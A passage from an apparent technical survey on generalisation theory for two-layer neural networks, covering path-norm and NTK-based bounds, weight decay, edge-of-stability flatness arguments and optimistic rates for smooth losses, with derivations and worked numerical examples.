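4. Divide each neuron's change by the distance it moved, and pull the distances out as the path norm $\kappa_0$. Within a shell the distance is known to within a factor of 2, so the single-neuron calculation goes through with a loss of at most 2.
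5. Take the largest score over all neurons and shells. There are about $m$ times $\log m$ combinations, and a maximum over that many costs only the square root of a logarithm, which is the source of $c_m$.

A union over norm levels, this time for three norms at once, then lets the final bound use the values measured after training.

They also proved a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output. Consider the class with $\|v\| \le R_V$ and $\|W - W_0\|_F \le R_W$, and let $r_0$ be the length of the shortest starting weight vector. If $R_W \ge r_0$ and the inputs have length 1, the complexity is at least

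$$\frac{(R_W - r_0)R_V}{4\sqrt2\,\sqrt{n}} + \frac{R_V}{2\sqrt2\, n}\Big(\sum_{r}\sum_i \sigma\big(x_i^\top w_r^{(0)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

To get the movement part, they switch off every neuron except the one with the shortest starting vector, which can then move to any position within $R_W - r_0$ of zero. Even this single neuron is at least half as complex as a linear function, because $z = \sigma(z) - \sigma(-z)$. The upper bound has the same form apart from constants, the logarithm and the offset $r_0$, so no better analysis of this class could remove either part. These bounds describe the complexity of the class, though, and a particular trained network may have a much smaller gap. Vardi and colleagues add that the complexity of the outputs can overstate the number of examples needed, because it grows with the range of the outputs, which a bounded loss cuts off. For example, linear functions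 in $d$ dimensions shatter at most about $d$ points, however large their weights.

The following table summarises how width enters each bound on a two-layer network.

| What the class limits | Activation | Effect of the width | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | ReLU | none | Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro |
| Frobenius norm of $W$ | any Lipschitz, zero at zero | none | Vardi and colleagues |
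| Spectral norm of $W$ | ReLU | required sample grows in proportion to $m$ | Vardi and colleagues |
| Spectral norm of $W$ | power series | none | Vardi and colleagues |
| Frobenius distance from $W_0$ | smooth, zero at zero | none, given $\|W_0\|$ | Magen and Shamir |
| Path norm of the distance from $W_0$ | any Lipschitz | $\sqrt{\ln m}$, plus the frozen-layer part | Lei and Xie |

### Experiments with up to 262,144 neurons

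Lei and Xie computed their bound, with all its constants, for ReLU networks trained either to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits (13,007 training images) or to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 training images). They scaled each image to length 1 and varied the width from $2^6$ to $2^{18}$ on MNIST and to $2^{17}$ on CIFAR-10. The widest network had about 268 million hidden weights, or roughly 20,000 per training image. They trained both layers with stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss and repeated each run with five random seeds.

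The bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks and depended little on the width. The comparison covered the standard path-norm bound and bounds from seven earlier works, again including all constants, and no other bound stayed below 1 throughout. The one exception on constants was the bound by Magen and Shamir, which requires a smooth activation. Its smoothness constant was left out, which favoured that bound. The comparison is strong because all the bounds were computed for the same trained networks. On MNIST, the path norm of the distance from initialisation was also much smaller than the standard path norm and hardly changed as the networks grew.

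The bound covers the ramp loss with threshold 1, not the logistic loss used to train the networks. The guarantee for the test error rate is therefore the training ramp loss plus the bound, and the training ramp loss also penalizes correct answers whose margin is below 1. A bound below 1 is not vacuous, but a useful guarantee must be below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing between two classes.

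Training was also short. Lei and Xie used a learning rate of 0.001 and stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes over the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Stopping early leaves the weights close to their starting values, which keeps $\kappa_0$ small. Longer training would lower the training loss but could move the weights further, and the bound would rise in proportion to the path norm of that movement.

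## How gradient descent and weight decay keep the weights small

A norm-based bound guarantees a low test loss only for a network that has both a small training loss and a small norm. Stopping training early can keep the norm smaller but leave the training loss higher. Theorists have found several conditions under which a network provably has both. The network can be so wide that no neuron needs to move far, or a margin can separate the two classes in such a network's initial features. A penalty can keep the weights small. Gradient descent can also take steps so large that it cannot settle where the loss curves sharply, which limits the size of many of the weights.

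### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

Take the two-layer ReLU network with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, output weights $a_r$ fixed at plus or minus one, and inputs of length 1. Suppose training has to raise the output on an input $x$ by 1. Moving every weight vector $w_r$ by $2a_r x/\sqrt m$ is enough, because about half of the neurons are active on $x$ and each of them adds $2/m$. The Frobenius distance from initialisation is then 2 at every width, but each neuron moves only $2/\sqrt m$, which is 0.002 for a million neurons. Very few neurons therefore switch between active and inactive, and as long as none do, the output is a linear function of the hidden weights:

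$$f(x; W) \approx f(x; W_0) + \langle \nabla f(x; W_0),\, W - W_0\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x; W_0)$ lists how fast the output on $x$ changes with each hidden weight at the start of training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these lists for two inputs. It measures how much a training step that raises the output on one input also raises the output on the other. In the limit of infinite width it is

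$$K(x, x') = \frac{x^\top x'\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x^\top x')\big)}{2\pi},$$

which is the inner product of the inputs times the probability that a random neuron is active on both. It equals 1/2 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Let $H$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between the training inputs. Under gradient descent on the squared loss with step size $\eta$, the vector $u_t$ of outputs on the training inputs follows, to a good approximation,

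$$u_{t+1} - y = (I - \eta H)(u_t - y).$$

Split the label vector $y$ into components along the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $H$. Each step multiplies the error in component $i$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. All eigenvalues are positive if no two inputs are parallel, so the training loss goes to zero whatever the labels are. The steps form a geometric series, and adding them up gives the total movement of the weights:

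$$\|W - W_0\|_F^2 \approx y^\top H^{-1} y = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(v_i^\top y)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Label components with small eigenvalues therefore take a long time to learn and move the weights a long way.

Arora and colleagues turned this into a bound on the test loss. If the network is wide enough, the class of networks within Frobenius distance $B$ of the starting weights has Rademacher complexity of about $B/\sqrt{2n}$. Inserting the distance above and doubling the complexity gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

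$$L_D \le \sqrt{\frac{2\, y^\top H^{-1} y}{n}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/(\lambda_0\delta))}{n}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. The result holds for any loss between 0 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero when the output matches the label. For labels of plus or minus one it also bounds the error rate. The training loss does not appear because training has already driven it close to zero. The main term does not depend on the width, and anyone can compute it from the training data without training a network.

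A short calculation shows how the main term separates true from random labels. The diagonal entries of $H$ are 1/2, so its eigenvalues add up to $n/2$. Labels of plus or minus one form a vector of squared length $n$. If that vector lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $n/10$, then $y^\top H^{-1}y = 10$, and the main term is 0.045 for 10,000 examples. Random labels spread evenly over all eigenvectors on average, so the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of all the $1/\lambda_i$, which is at least $2n$ because the eigenvalues add up to $n/2$. The main term is then about 2 or more at every sample size. This makes the bound vacuous, as it should be, because random labels cannot be predicted.

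Arora and colleagues compared the main term with measured test error. They trained networks of 10,000 neurons on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images from each dataset, until the loss converged. They then repeated the training with a growing share of random labels. As that share grew, the main term rose, following nearly the same trend as the test error. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while the random labels were spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. This also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

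The bound is much weaker for general functions in high dimensions. For labels given by a linear function $\beta^\top x$, Arora and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is at most $3\|\beta\|$, so the main term is at most $0.042\,\|\beta\|$ for 10,000 examples. If the inputs spread evenly over all directions in 1,000 dimensions and $\|\beta\| = 1$, a typical label is only about 0.03 in size. Always predicting zero then gives an average absolute error of 0.025, which is below the bound. For labels of typical size 1, $\|\beta\|$ would be about 32 and the bound about 1.3.

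E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, object more generally that the bound does not rule out the required number of examples growing exponentially with the input dimension. They also prove that a sufficiently wide network, even with both layers trained, computes nearly the same function throughout training as a kernel method whose kernel depends only on how the weights are initialized. Such a network has the same weaknesses as kernel methods, including the slow learning of a single ReLU neuron in high dimensions described in the previous section.

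The other weak point is the width the proof requires. Arora and colleagues build on an earlier convergence theorem that needs a width of order $n^6$, times factors that depend on $\lambda_0$, $\delta$ and the scale of the starting weights. For 10,000 examples, $n^6$ is $10^{24}$, while their experiments used 10,000 neurons.

### Separating the classes with an NTK margin

Much of that width comes from requiring the network to fit every label exactly, whereas a classifier only needs outputs with the correct sign. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) uses this weaker requirement to reduce the width to a polylogarithmic function of the sample size and the target error.

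Their condition is a margin in the kernel's features. For each possible starting weight vector $z$, choose a vector $v(z)$ of length at most 1, which says how a neuron that starts at $z$ should move. The data have NTK margin $\gamma$ if some choice satisfies, for almost every example $(x,y)$ from the distribution,

$$y\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,v(z)^\top x \;\mathbf{1}(z^\top x > 0)\,\big] \ge \gamma,$$

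where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The margin is at most 1/2, since a neuron is active on a given input only half of the time. If a linear classifier already separates the data with margin $\gamma_0$, then using its direction for every $z$ gives $\gamma = \gamma_0/2$.

The argument for the logistic loss compares the trained weights with a reference point $\bar W$, which lies at distance $B$ from the initial weights in the separating direction.

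1. With high probability, the starting outputs on all $n$ training inputs are at most $\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}$ in size. Moving by $B$ adds about $B\gamma$ to every margin. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, so $B = \frac{4}{\gamma}\big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)} + \ln(4/\epsilon)\big)$ is enough to bring the loss at the reference point below $\epsilon/4$.
2. For step sizes $\eta \le 1$, each gradient step satisfies $\eta L_S(W_t) \le \|W_t - \bar W\|_F^2 - \|W_{t+1} - \bar W\|_F^2 + \eta\epsilon/2$. Adding up $T$ steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last. The average training loss is therefore at most $B^2/(\eta T) + \epsilon/2$, which equals $\epsilon$ after $T = 2B^2/(\eta\epsilon)$ steps.
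3. During these steps no neuron moves further than $4B/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. If $m \ge 4096\,B^2/\gamma^6$, few neurons switch on or off, and the linear approximation remains accurate enough for the first two steps.

Since $B$ depends on $n$ and $1/\epsilon$ only through logarithms, so does the required width.

For the test error, Ji and Telgarsky look at the size of the slope of the logistic loss. It always lies between 0 and 1 and is at least 1/2 on a wrong answer, so the error rate is at most twice its average. Because it is bounded, the Rademacher theorem applies to it. With probability at least $1 - 4\delta$, the step with the lowest training loss gives a network with

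$$\text{test error} \le 2\epsilon + \frac{16\big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)} + \ln(4/\epsilon)\big)}{\gamma^2\sqrt n} + 6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Bringing the middle term down to $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(\gamma^4\epsilon^2)$ examples, up to logarithms.

The required width grows only polylogarithmically, but the constants are large even in the best case. With the largest possible margin, $\gamma = 1/2$, and with $\epsilon = 0.01$, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 2.2 billion neurons, and the middle term is about 7.3. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take nearly 70 million examples.

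The theorem's guarantee also depends on the margin. Ji and Telgarsky prove that for random labels the NTK margin on the training set is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9. The theorem would then require at least $400n^2$ examples, more than the $n$ available, so it does not guarantee good generalisation from random labels.

### Fresh examples and the faster rate

Ji and Telgarsky also analyse a variant that takes a single gradient step on each example. It needs only about $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an average test error of $\epsilon$. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many examples, instead of a hundred times as many.

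The improvement comes from evaluating the network on each example before training on it. When example $i$ arrives, the current network $W_i$ depends only on the earlier examples, so the new example serves as held-out data. We record the size of the loss slope on this example before taking the gradient step. In expectation, this exactly equals the average slope size of $W_i$ over the whole distribution. The proof therefore doesn't need Rademacher complexity, which the training-set version needed because its final network depends on every example used to evaluate it.

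Two facts then limit the test error. The argument with the reference point shows that the scores add up to at most a constant times $1/\gamma^2$, up to logarithms, however long the run is. The sum of the expected values also cannot be much larger than the sum of the recorded scores. A score between 0 and 1 with a small mean $p$ has a variance of at most $p$, so the sum of $n$ such scores typically strays from its expected value by about $\sqrt{np}$, much less than $\sqrt n$. A concentration inequality for sums of this kind gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

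$$\sum_{i}\text{expected score of } W_i \;\le\; 4\sum_i \text{recorded score of } W_i + 4\ln(1/\delta).$$

The right-hand side stays nearly constant as $n$ grows, so the average over the run falls like $1/n$.

This guarantee covers the average error of the networks along the run, so a single network, including the last one, could be worse. For training on a fixed dataset, Ji and Telgarsky note that a bound based on the smoothness of the loss also reduces the dependence on the error to $1/\epsilon$, but with large constants.

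### Penalties on the weights

Both kernel analyses keep each neuron near its random starting point, so the network can hardly develop new features. An explicit penalty on the weights works without this restriction. E and colleagues minimise

$$L_S(f) + \mu\,(\kappa_1 + 1), \qquad \mu \ge 4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_1$ is the path norm with each input weight vector measured by the sum of its absolute values. The smallest allowed $\mu$ is exactly the factor by which $\kappa_1 + 1$ enters their bound on the generalisation gap. Up to small terms, the penalised training loss is therefore itself an upper bound on the test loss, and minimising it minimises the bound.

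They measured the effect on ReLU networks with 10,000 neurons, trained for 10,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The two tasks were telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart and telling the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Task | Examples | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | $\kappa_1/\sqrt n$ |
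|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | no | 100% | 84.5% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | yes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | no | 100% | 70.5% | 507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | yes | 91.0% | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | no | 100% | 98.8% | 58 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | yes | 98.1% | 97.8% | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 100 | no | 100% | 78.7% | 162 |
| MNIST | 100 | yes | 100% | 74.9% | 0.41 |

The penalty reduced the norm by a factor of hundreds but changed test accuracy by at most four points. On the larger CIFAR-10 task, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 15.5 points to 0.5. Without the penalty, the path norm grew with the width, but it stayed almost constant with the penalty.

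However, the last column leaves out the constants. For the larger CIFAR-10 task with the penalty, $\kappa_1$ is 14, and the full complexity term is about 2.5. The clipped squared loss in the theorem never exceeds 1/2, so the bound is still vacuous. The experiments also set $\mu$ to a tenth of the smallest value that the theorem allows. Finally, the theorem covers only the exact minimiser of the penalised loss, and nobody knows whether Adam found it.

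Practitioners usually penalise the sum of the squares of all the weights instead, which is called weight decay. For two-layer ReLU networks, this penalty is closely related to the path norm. Each neuron satisfies $v_r^2 + \|w_r\|^2 \ge 2|v_r|\,\|w_r\|$, with equality when $|v_r| = \|w_r\|$. Multiplying $w_r$ by a positive constant and dividing $v_r$ by the same constant does not change the function, so any minimiser of the penalised loss has $|v_r| = \|w_r\|$ for every neuron. Its sum of squares is then twice its path norm.

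Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) study the network that minimises the logistic loss plus a very small amount of weight decay in *Regularization Matters*. For small penalties the total is roughly $e^{-\|\Theta\|^2\gamma_\Theta} + \mu\|\Theta\|^2$, where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights and $\gamma_\Theta$ is the smallest margin on the training set after scaling the weights to norm 1. A network with a larger $\gamma_\Theta$ achieves the same loss with smaller weights. Wei and colleagues prove that as $\mu$ goes to zero, the minimiser's margin approaches the largest margin that any network of that architecture can reach. Adding neurons cannot reduce this largest margin, so a bound based on it does not get worse with the width.

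They then constructed a distribution that such a network learns from far fewer examples than the kernel does. Inputs have $d$ coordinates, and only the first two determine the label. These two are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ with label $+1$, or $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ with label $-1$, each pair having probability 1/4. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs.

Four neurons are enough to classify every input correctly, because

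$$\sigma(x_1) + \sigma(-x_1) - \sigma(x_2) - \sigma(-x_2) = |x_1| - |x_2|$$

equals the label. This network has path norm 4 and margin 1, and the inputs have length $\sqrt{d-1}$. The path-norm bound from the previous section then limits the test error of the maximum-margin network to about $16\sqrt{d/n}$, plus a small confidence term. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to $d$.

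The kernel needs on the order of $d^2$ examples. Wei and colleagues prove that with up to $d^2$ examples, with probability at least $1 - d^{-5}$, every weighted sum of NTK values at the training inputs makes errors on at least a constant fraction of the distribution. Intuitively, this is because the label equals $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, a combination of two of the roughly $d^2/2$ products of coordinates. The kernel is fixed in advance and symmetric in the coordinates, so it cannot favour these two products over the rest. A network that trains its hidden layer can turn its neurons towards the first two coordinates.

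Ji and Telgarsky show that $d^2$ samples are also enough for the kernel, up to logarithms, because the NTK margin of this distribution is at least $1/(60d)$ once the inputs have length 1. They also prove that if the width is at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$, then with probability 1/2 the starting features cannot separate four suitably chosen points, so a kernel analysis of a narrow network can fail at its first step.

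The comparison concerns growth rates. For $d = 1{,}000$, the constant in $16\sqrt{d/n}$ means that certifying a 10% error takes about 26 million examples, while the lower bound for the kernel applies only up to a million. Wei and colleagues also trained networks on 200 examples in 20 dimensions, labelled by a network with 10 hidden neurons. From the same starting weights, which had variance 1, networks trained with weight decay reached a larger margin and a higher test accuracy than networks trained without it, and they moved further from initialisation.

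The weak point is again the proof that training reaches the minimiser. Wei and colleagues prove this only in the limit of infinite width, and for a noisy version of gradient descent that restarts a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step. The number of steps is then polynomial in the dimension and the accuracy. The proof also assumes a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU.

### Weight decay over a long training run

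A September 2026 analysis follows weight decay along the training run itself. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, study the squared loss and updates of the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\mu)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_S(\theta_t).$$

Early in training, the gradient of the training loss dominates the weight updates. Once the network fits the training data, that gradient is close to zero, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights.

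To connect this to the test loss, they divide the input space into cells, one around each training input. The squared test error is then at most the sum of three terms:

- The data error is three times the error of a lookup table that answers every input in a cell with the label of that cell's training example.
- The optimisation error measures how far the network's outputs on the training inputs are from the labels, and weights each example by the probability of its cell.
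- The prediction variation measures how much the network's output changes within a cell.

The first term does not depend on training. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a period of training, the training loss stays at most of order $\eta^2$ and its gradient at most of order $\eta$, which controls the second term. Each step multiplies the prediction variation by at most $1 - 2\eta\mu$, down to a floor. The floor depends on the training gradient divided by $\mu$, on the penalised loss at the start of the period, and on how closely each layer follows a scaling rule like that of the ReLU.

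This may explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new examples only much later. With a step size of 0.1 and $\mu = 0.0005$, the factor is 0.9999 per step. Halving the prediction variation then takes about 6,900 steps, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000, even if the network fits the training data within a few hundred steps. The delayed improvement occurs only if training stays near the minimisers long enough.

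The result relies on strong assumptions. It covers networks in which each layer adds its output to its input, with infinitely differentiable activations, so it does not apply directly to two-layer ReLU networks. At least one layer must have more weights than the number of training examples times the output dimension. Wang and colleagues also assume that the weight settings with zero training loss separate the starting weights from the region around zero, so weights that shrink toward zero must pass close to one of those settings.

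They do not give a rate in the sample size either. Because the bound includes three times the error of the lookup table, it can never show that the network does better than the table. In high dimensions, such a table may need an enormous number of examples.

### Large steps and flat solutions

The step size can limit the weights even without a penalty on their size. Near a minimum with curvature $h$ in one direction, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by $1 - \eta h$. If $h > 2/\eta$, the distance grows with every step, so gradient descent cannot settle there. In experiments with neural networks, the largest curvature of the training loss often rises to about $2/\eta$ during training and then stays near that value. This regime is called the edge of stability. Larger steps therefore restrict training to flatter solutions.

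For the squared loss, flatness limits the weights. When the training loss is zero, the matrix of second derivatives is the average over the training examples of $\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top$. A neuron with large weights that is active on many examples has a large gradient on all of them, which makes the curvature large. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, use a precise version of this fact. If the largest curvature is at most $2/\eta$ and the inputs have length at most $R$, then

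$$\sum_{r=1}^m |v_r|\,\|w_r\|\,g_r \le \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac12 + (R+1)\sqrt{2L_S}.$$

The left-hand side is a path norm with an extra factor $g_r$ for each neuron. The inequality holds at any width. With $R = 1$ and zero training loss, the right-hand side is 9.5 at step size 0.1 and 99.5 at step size 0.01.

The extra weight is at most the product of three factors: the squared fraction of training inputs on which the neuron is active, its average activation on those inputs when its input weight vector is scaled to length 1, and a number between 1 and $\sqrt{1+R^2}$. A neuron active on half of the data can therefore have only moderate weights. For a neuron active on one example in 10,000, the squared fraction is $10^{-8}$, so $|v_r|\,\|w_r\|$ can reach hundreds of millions when the right-hand side is 9.5.

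Whether this matters depends on the geometry of the data. If all the inputs lie on a sphere, a plane can separate any one of them from the rest, so a network with one neuron per training example can store every label. With labels of size at most 1 and inputs of length 1, each neuron adds at most $\sqrt2/n^2$ to the left-hand side, so together they add at most $\sqrt2/n$, or 0.00014 for 10,000 examples. Liang and colleagues construct networks on the sphere that fit any training labels exactly and also meet the curvature condition itself, so flatness alone cannot guarantee generalisation on such data.

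Liang and colleagues prove bounds for other distributions by dividing the inputs into a deep and a shallow region. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data that any plane through it leaves on one side. Every neuron whose boundary crosses the deep region is active on a sizeable fraction of the data, so flatness limits its weights and the path-norm argument applies. Flatness gives little control in the shallow region, so the proof there uses only the probability that an input falls in it. The guarantee weakens as more of the probability moves towards the edge of a ball, and Liang and colleagues prove lower bounds that show the same trend. An earlier 2025 paper, also led by Liang, had shown that the guarantee suffers from the curse of dimensionality when inputs are spread uniformly over a ball.

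The bound improves when the inputs lie on a union of $k$-dimensional balls inside a space of higher dimension. The gap is then at most of order $n^{-1/(2k+4)}$, up to logarithms, so the exponent depends on $k$ and not on the dimension of the surrounding space. Experiments on synthetic data were consistent with this. The rate is still slow. For $k = 2$ it is $n^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples, and for $k = 10$ it takes about 17 million times as many.

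These results apply to any network that meets the curvature condition, whether or not training has converged. They bound only the gap between training and test loss, so a small training loss must be shown separately. Liang and colleagues assume the curvature condition because experiments support it, and do not prove that gradient descent always reaches a network that meets it.

The argument does not carry over to the logistic loss when the network classifies all its training examples correctly. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by $c$ multiplies its margins by $c^2$ and leaves its predictions unchanged. The first and second derivatives of the logistic loss at margin $z$ are at most $e^{-z}$ in size, so if the smallest original margin is $\theta > 0$, the curvature of the training loss is at most $e^{-c^2\theta}$ times a quadratic function of $c$, which goes to zero as $c$ grows.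 Any network that fits its training labels, including one that memorised random labels, therefore has a scaled copy that is as flat as one likes and has the same test error rate. This is impossible with the squared loss, because scaling the outputs would spoil the fit. A flatness condition for the logistic loss can limit overfitting only if something else, such as a limit on the norm of the weights, rules out this scaling.

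## Faster rates when the training loss is close to zero

The Rademacher theorem adds the same term of order $1/\sqrt n$ whether the training loss is 0.5 or zero. This term is larger than necessary when the training loss is near zero, even for a single network fixed in advance. A classifier with error rate $p$ makes no mistake on $n$ examples with probability $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. If it makes no mistake on 10,000 examples, its error rate is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.012, because it does not account for how little the number of mistakes varies when mistakes are rare. Extending the better bound to a whole class of networks requires a loss that is both smooth and non-negative.

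### Why a small loss has a small slope

Let $\phi$ be a function that is never negative and whose slope changes by at most $H$ times the change in its argument. Then at every point $t$,

$$|\phi'(t)| \le \sqrt{2H\,\phi(t)}.$$

To prove this, move from $t$ to $t+s$. The slope along the way stays within $H|s|$ of $\phi'(t)$, so

$$\phi(t+s) \le \phi(t) + \phi'(t)\,s + \tfrac{H}{2}s^2.$$

Setting $s = -\phi'(t)/H$ makes the right-hand side $\phi(t) - \phi'(t)^2/(2H)$. The left-hand side is at least zero, so $\phi'(t)^2 \le 2H\phi(t)$. Intuitively, a function that is steep where its value is close to zero would fall below zero before its slope could flatten out. In *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari prove the inequality with 4 in place of 2.

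For the squared loss, where $H = 1$, the two sides are equal. For the logistic loss, where $H = 1/4$, the inequality limits the slope to at most 0.07 when the loss is 0.01. The true slope is about 0.01, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds the loss itself. The bounds in this section do not cover the ramp loss, because its slope keeps the size $1/\theta$ until the loss reaches zero. They can still limit the error rate through the logistic loss.

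### The faster bound and localisation

The basic proof multiplies the complexity of the class by $G$, the steepest slope of the loss. Suppose we could use the slope that goes with the network's own test loss instead, which is of order $\sqrt{H L_D}$. Write $r = H\,\mathfrak{R}^2$, where $\mathfrak{R}$ is the complexity. The bound would then be $L_D \le L_S + c\sqrt{L_D\, r}$ for some constant $c$. Any non-negative numbers with $A \le B + C\sqrt A$ also satisfy $\sqrt A \le \sqrt B + C$, and therefore $A \le B + C\sqrt B + C^2$. This gives

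$$L_D - L_S \le c\sqrt{L_S\, r} + c^2 r.$$

The second term falls like $1/n$, and the first disappears when the training loss is zero.

The theorem of Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari has this form. For a non-negative, $H$-smooth loss that varies by at most $b$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$L_D \le L_S + K\left[\sqrt{L_S}\left(\sqrt{r}\,\ln^{1.5} n + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right) + r\ln^3 n + \frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right],$$

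where $K$ is a number below 100,000. The ceiling $b$ appears only in the confidence terms.

The short calculation above leaves two difficulties. One is that contraction uses a single slope for the whole class, including networks with a large loss. The proof therefore uses localisation, which considers only the networks with training loss at most $s$, and shows that the complexity of their losses is of order $\sqrt{Hs}\,\mathfrak{R}$, up to logarithms. This equals $s$ when $s = H\mathfrak{R}^2 = r$. For networks with a loss well above $r$, the random error is smaller than the loss, so training and test loss agree to within a constant factor. For the others, both losses are at most of order $r$.

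The other difficulty is that the training loss is an average, so a few examples may still have a large loss and a steep slope. The proof compares pairs of networks whose outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every training example. On each example, smoothness bounds the squared difference between their losses by a constant times $H\epsilon^2$ times the sum of the two losses. The average of this bound over the examples is at most of order $Hs\epsilon^2$, even if a few of the losses are large.

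This step needs outputs that are close on every example, not just on average. To count how many networks it takes to approximate the class this closely, the proof uses the number of points that the class can shatter. Those points need not be the training inputs, so the theorem uses the worst-case complexity, which is the largest Rademacher complexity on any $n$ possible inputs. For networks with path norm at most $\kappa$ and inputs of length 1, the earlier bound of $2\kappa/\sqrt n$ holds for every set of inputs, so it also bounds the worst-case complexity. If the lengths vary, the bound depends on the longest possible input.

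### An example with numbers

Take linear functions with squared norm 100 on inputs of length 1, so that $\mathfrak{R}^2 = 100/n$. Set $G = H = 1$ and leave out constants, logarithms and confidence terms. The basic gap is then $\sqrt{100/n}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples and 0.01 for a million, whatever the training loss. The faster bound on the gap depends on the training loss:

| Training loss | Gap, 10,000 examples | Gap, 1,000,000 examples |
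|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.010 |

When the training loss is zero, the faster bound needs 10,000 examples to guarantee a gap of 0.01 between test and training loss, while the basic bound needs a million. When the training loss is 1, the faster bound has no advantage.

At zero training loss, the main term in the proof is about $290{,}000\,\ln^3(64n)\,r$. Because of these large factors, it falls below 1 in this example only at nearly a trillion examples, while the basic bound, with all its constants and $b = 1$, falls below 1 at about 600. The theorem therefore helps show how a bound scales, but it is not useful for certifying a particular network.

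For linear functions, a different proof gives much better constants. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari analyse one pass of stochastic gradient descent with averaged weights. If some linear function with squared norm 100 has zero test loss, the expected test loss after 10,000 examples is at most 0.02. The proof requires the loss to be convex in the weights, which is not the case for a network with a trained hidden layer.

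### When the fast rate is impossible

The fast rate can fail for a loss with a sharp corner, even when a perfect predictor exists. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* has an example like this one. The inputs are $2n$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, all equally likely, and each has a label of $+1/\sqrt{2n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{2n}$ with a random sign. A linear function of norm 1 fits every label. A sample of $n$ examples reveals at most half of the signs, and on each remaining input any prediction has an expected absolute error of at least $1/\sqrt{2n}$. The expected test loss is therefore at least $0.35/\sqrt n$. With the squared loss, predicting zero on an unseen input gives a loss of only $1/(4n)$.

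Noise in the labels also prevents the fast rate, even with the squared loss. Suppose there are 1,000 perpendicular inputs, and the average label of each is $+0.016$ or $-0.016$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. A sample of 10,000 examples contains each input about ten times, so averaging its labels leaves noise of about 0.032, twice the size of the true average. Whether the learner relies on the sample averages or ignores them, its loss exceeds the best possible loss $L^*$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{L^*/n}$. To keep the excess at this order as the sample grows, the example needs more inputs, because with a fixed number of dimensions $d$, the squared loss allows an excess of order $d/n$ even with noise.

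### Two-layer ReLU networks

For networks, the gain from the faster theorem depends on the complexity bound. Ji and Telgarsky showed that, for data with NTK margin $\gamma$, gradient descent stays within a class of complexity about $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$. Squaring this gives $1/(\gamma^4 n)$, which is better in $n$ but worse in the margin. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the complexity bound and reaches $1/(\gamma^2 n)$. For a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.01, again without constants and logarithms, the three rates require 100 million, 1 million and 10,000 examples, respectively.

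The network is the same as Ji and Telgarsky's, except that its neurons start in pairs that cancel, so its output is zero at initialization. The proof for the logistic loss has five steps.

1. As in Ji and Telgarsky's proof, a good reference network $\bar W$ lies near the start. Here it is a distance $2\ln T/\gamma$ away and has loss at most $1/T$ on every training example, where $T$ is the number of steps. Let $C = 3\eta T L_S(\bar W) + \|W_0 - \bar W\|_F^2$. This is about $4\ln^2 T/\gamma^2$.
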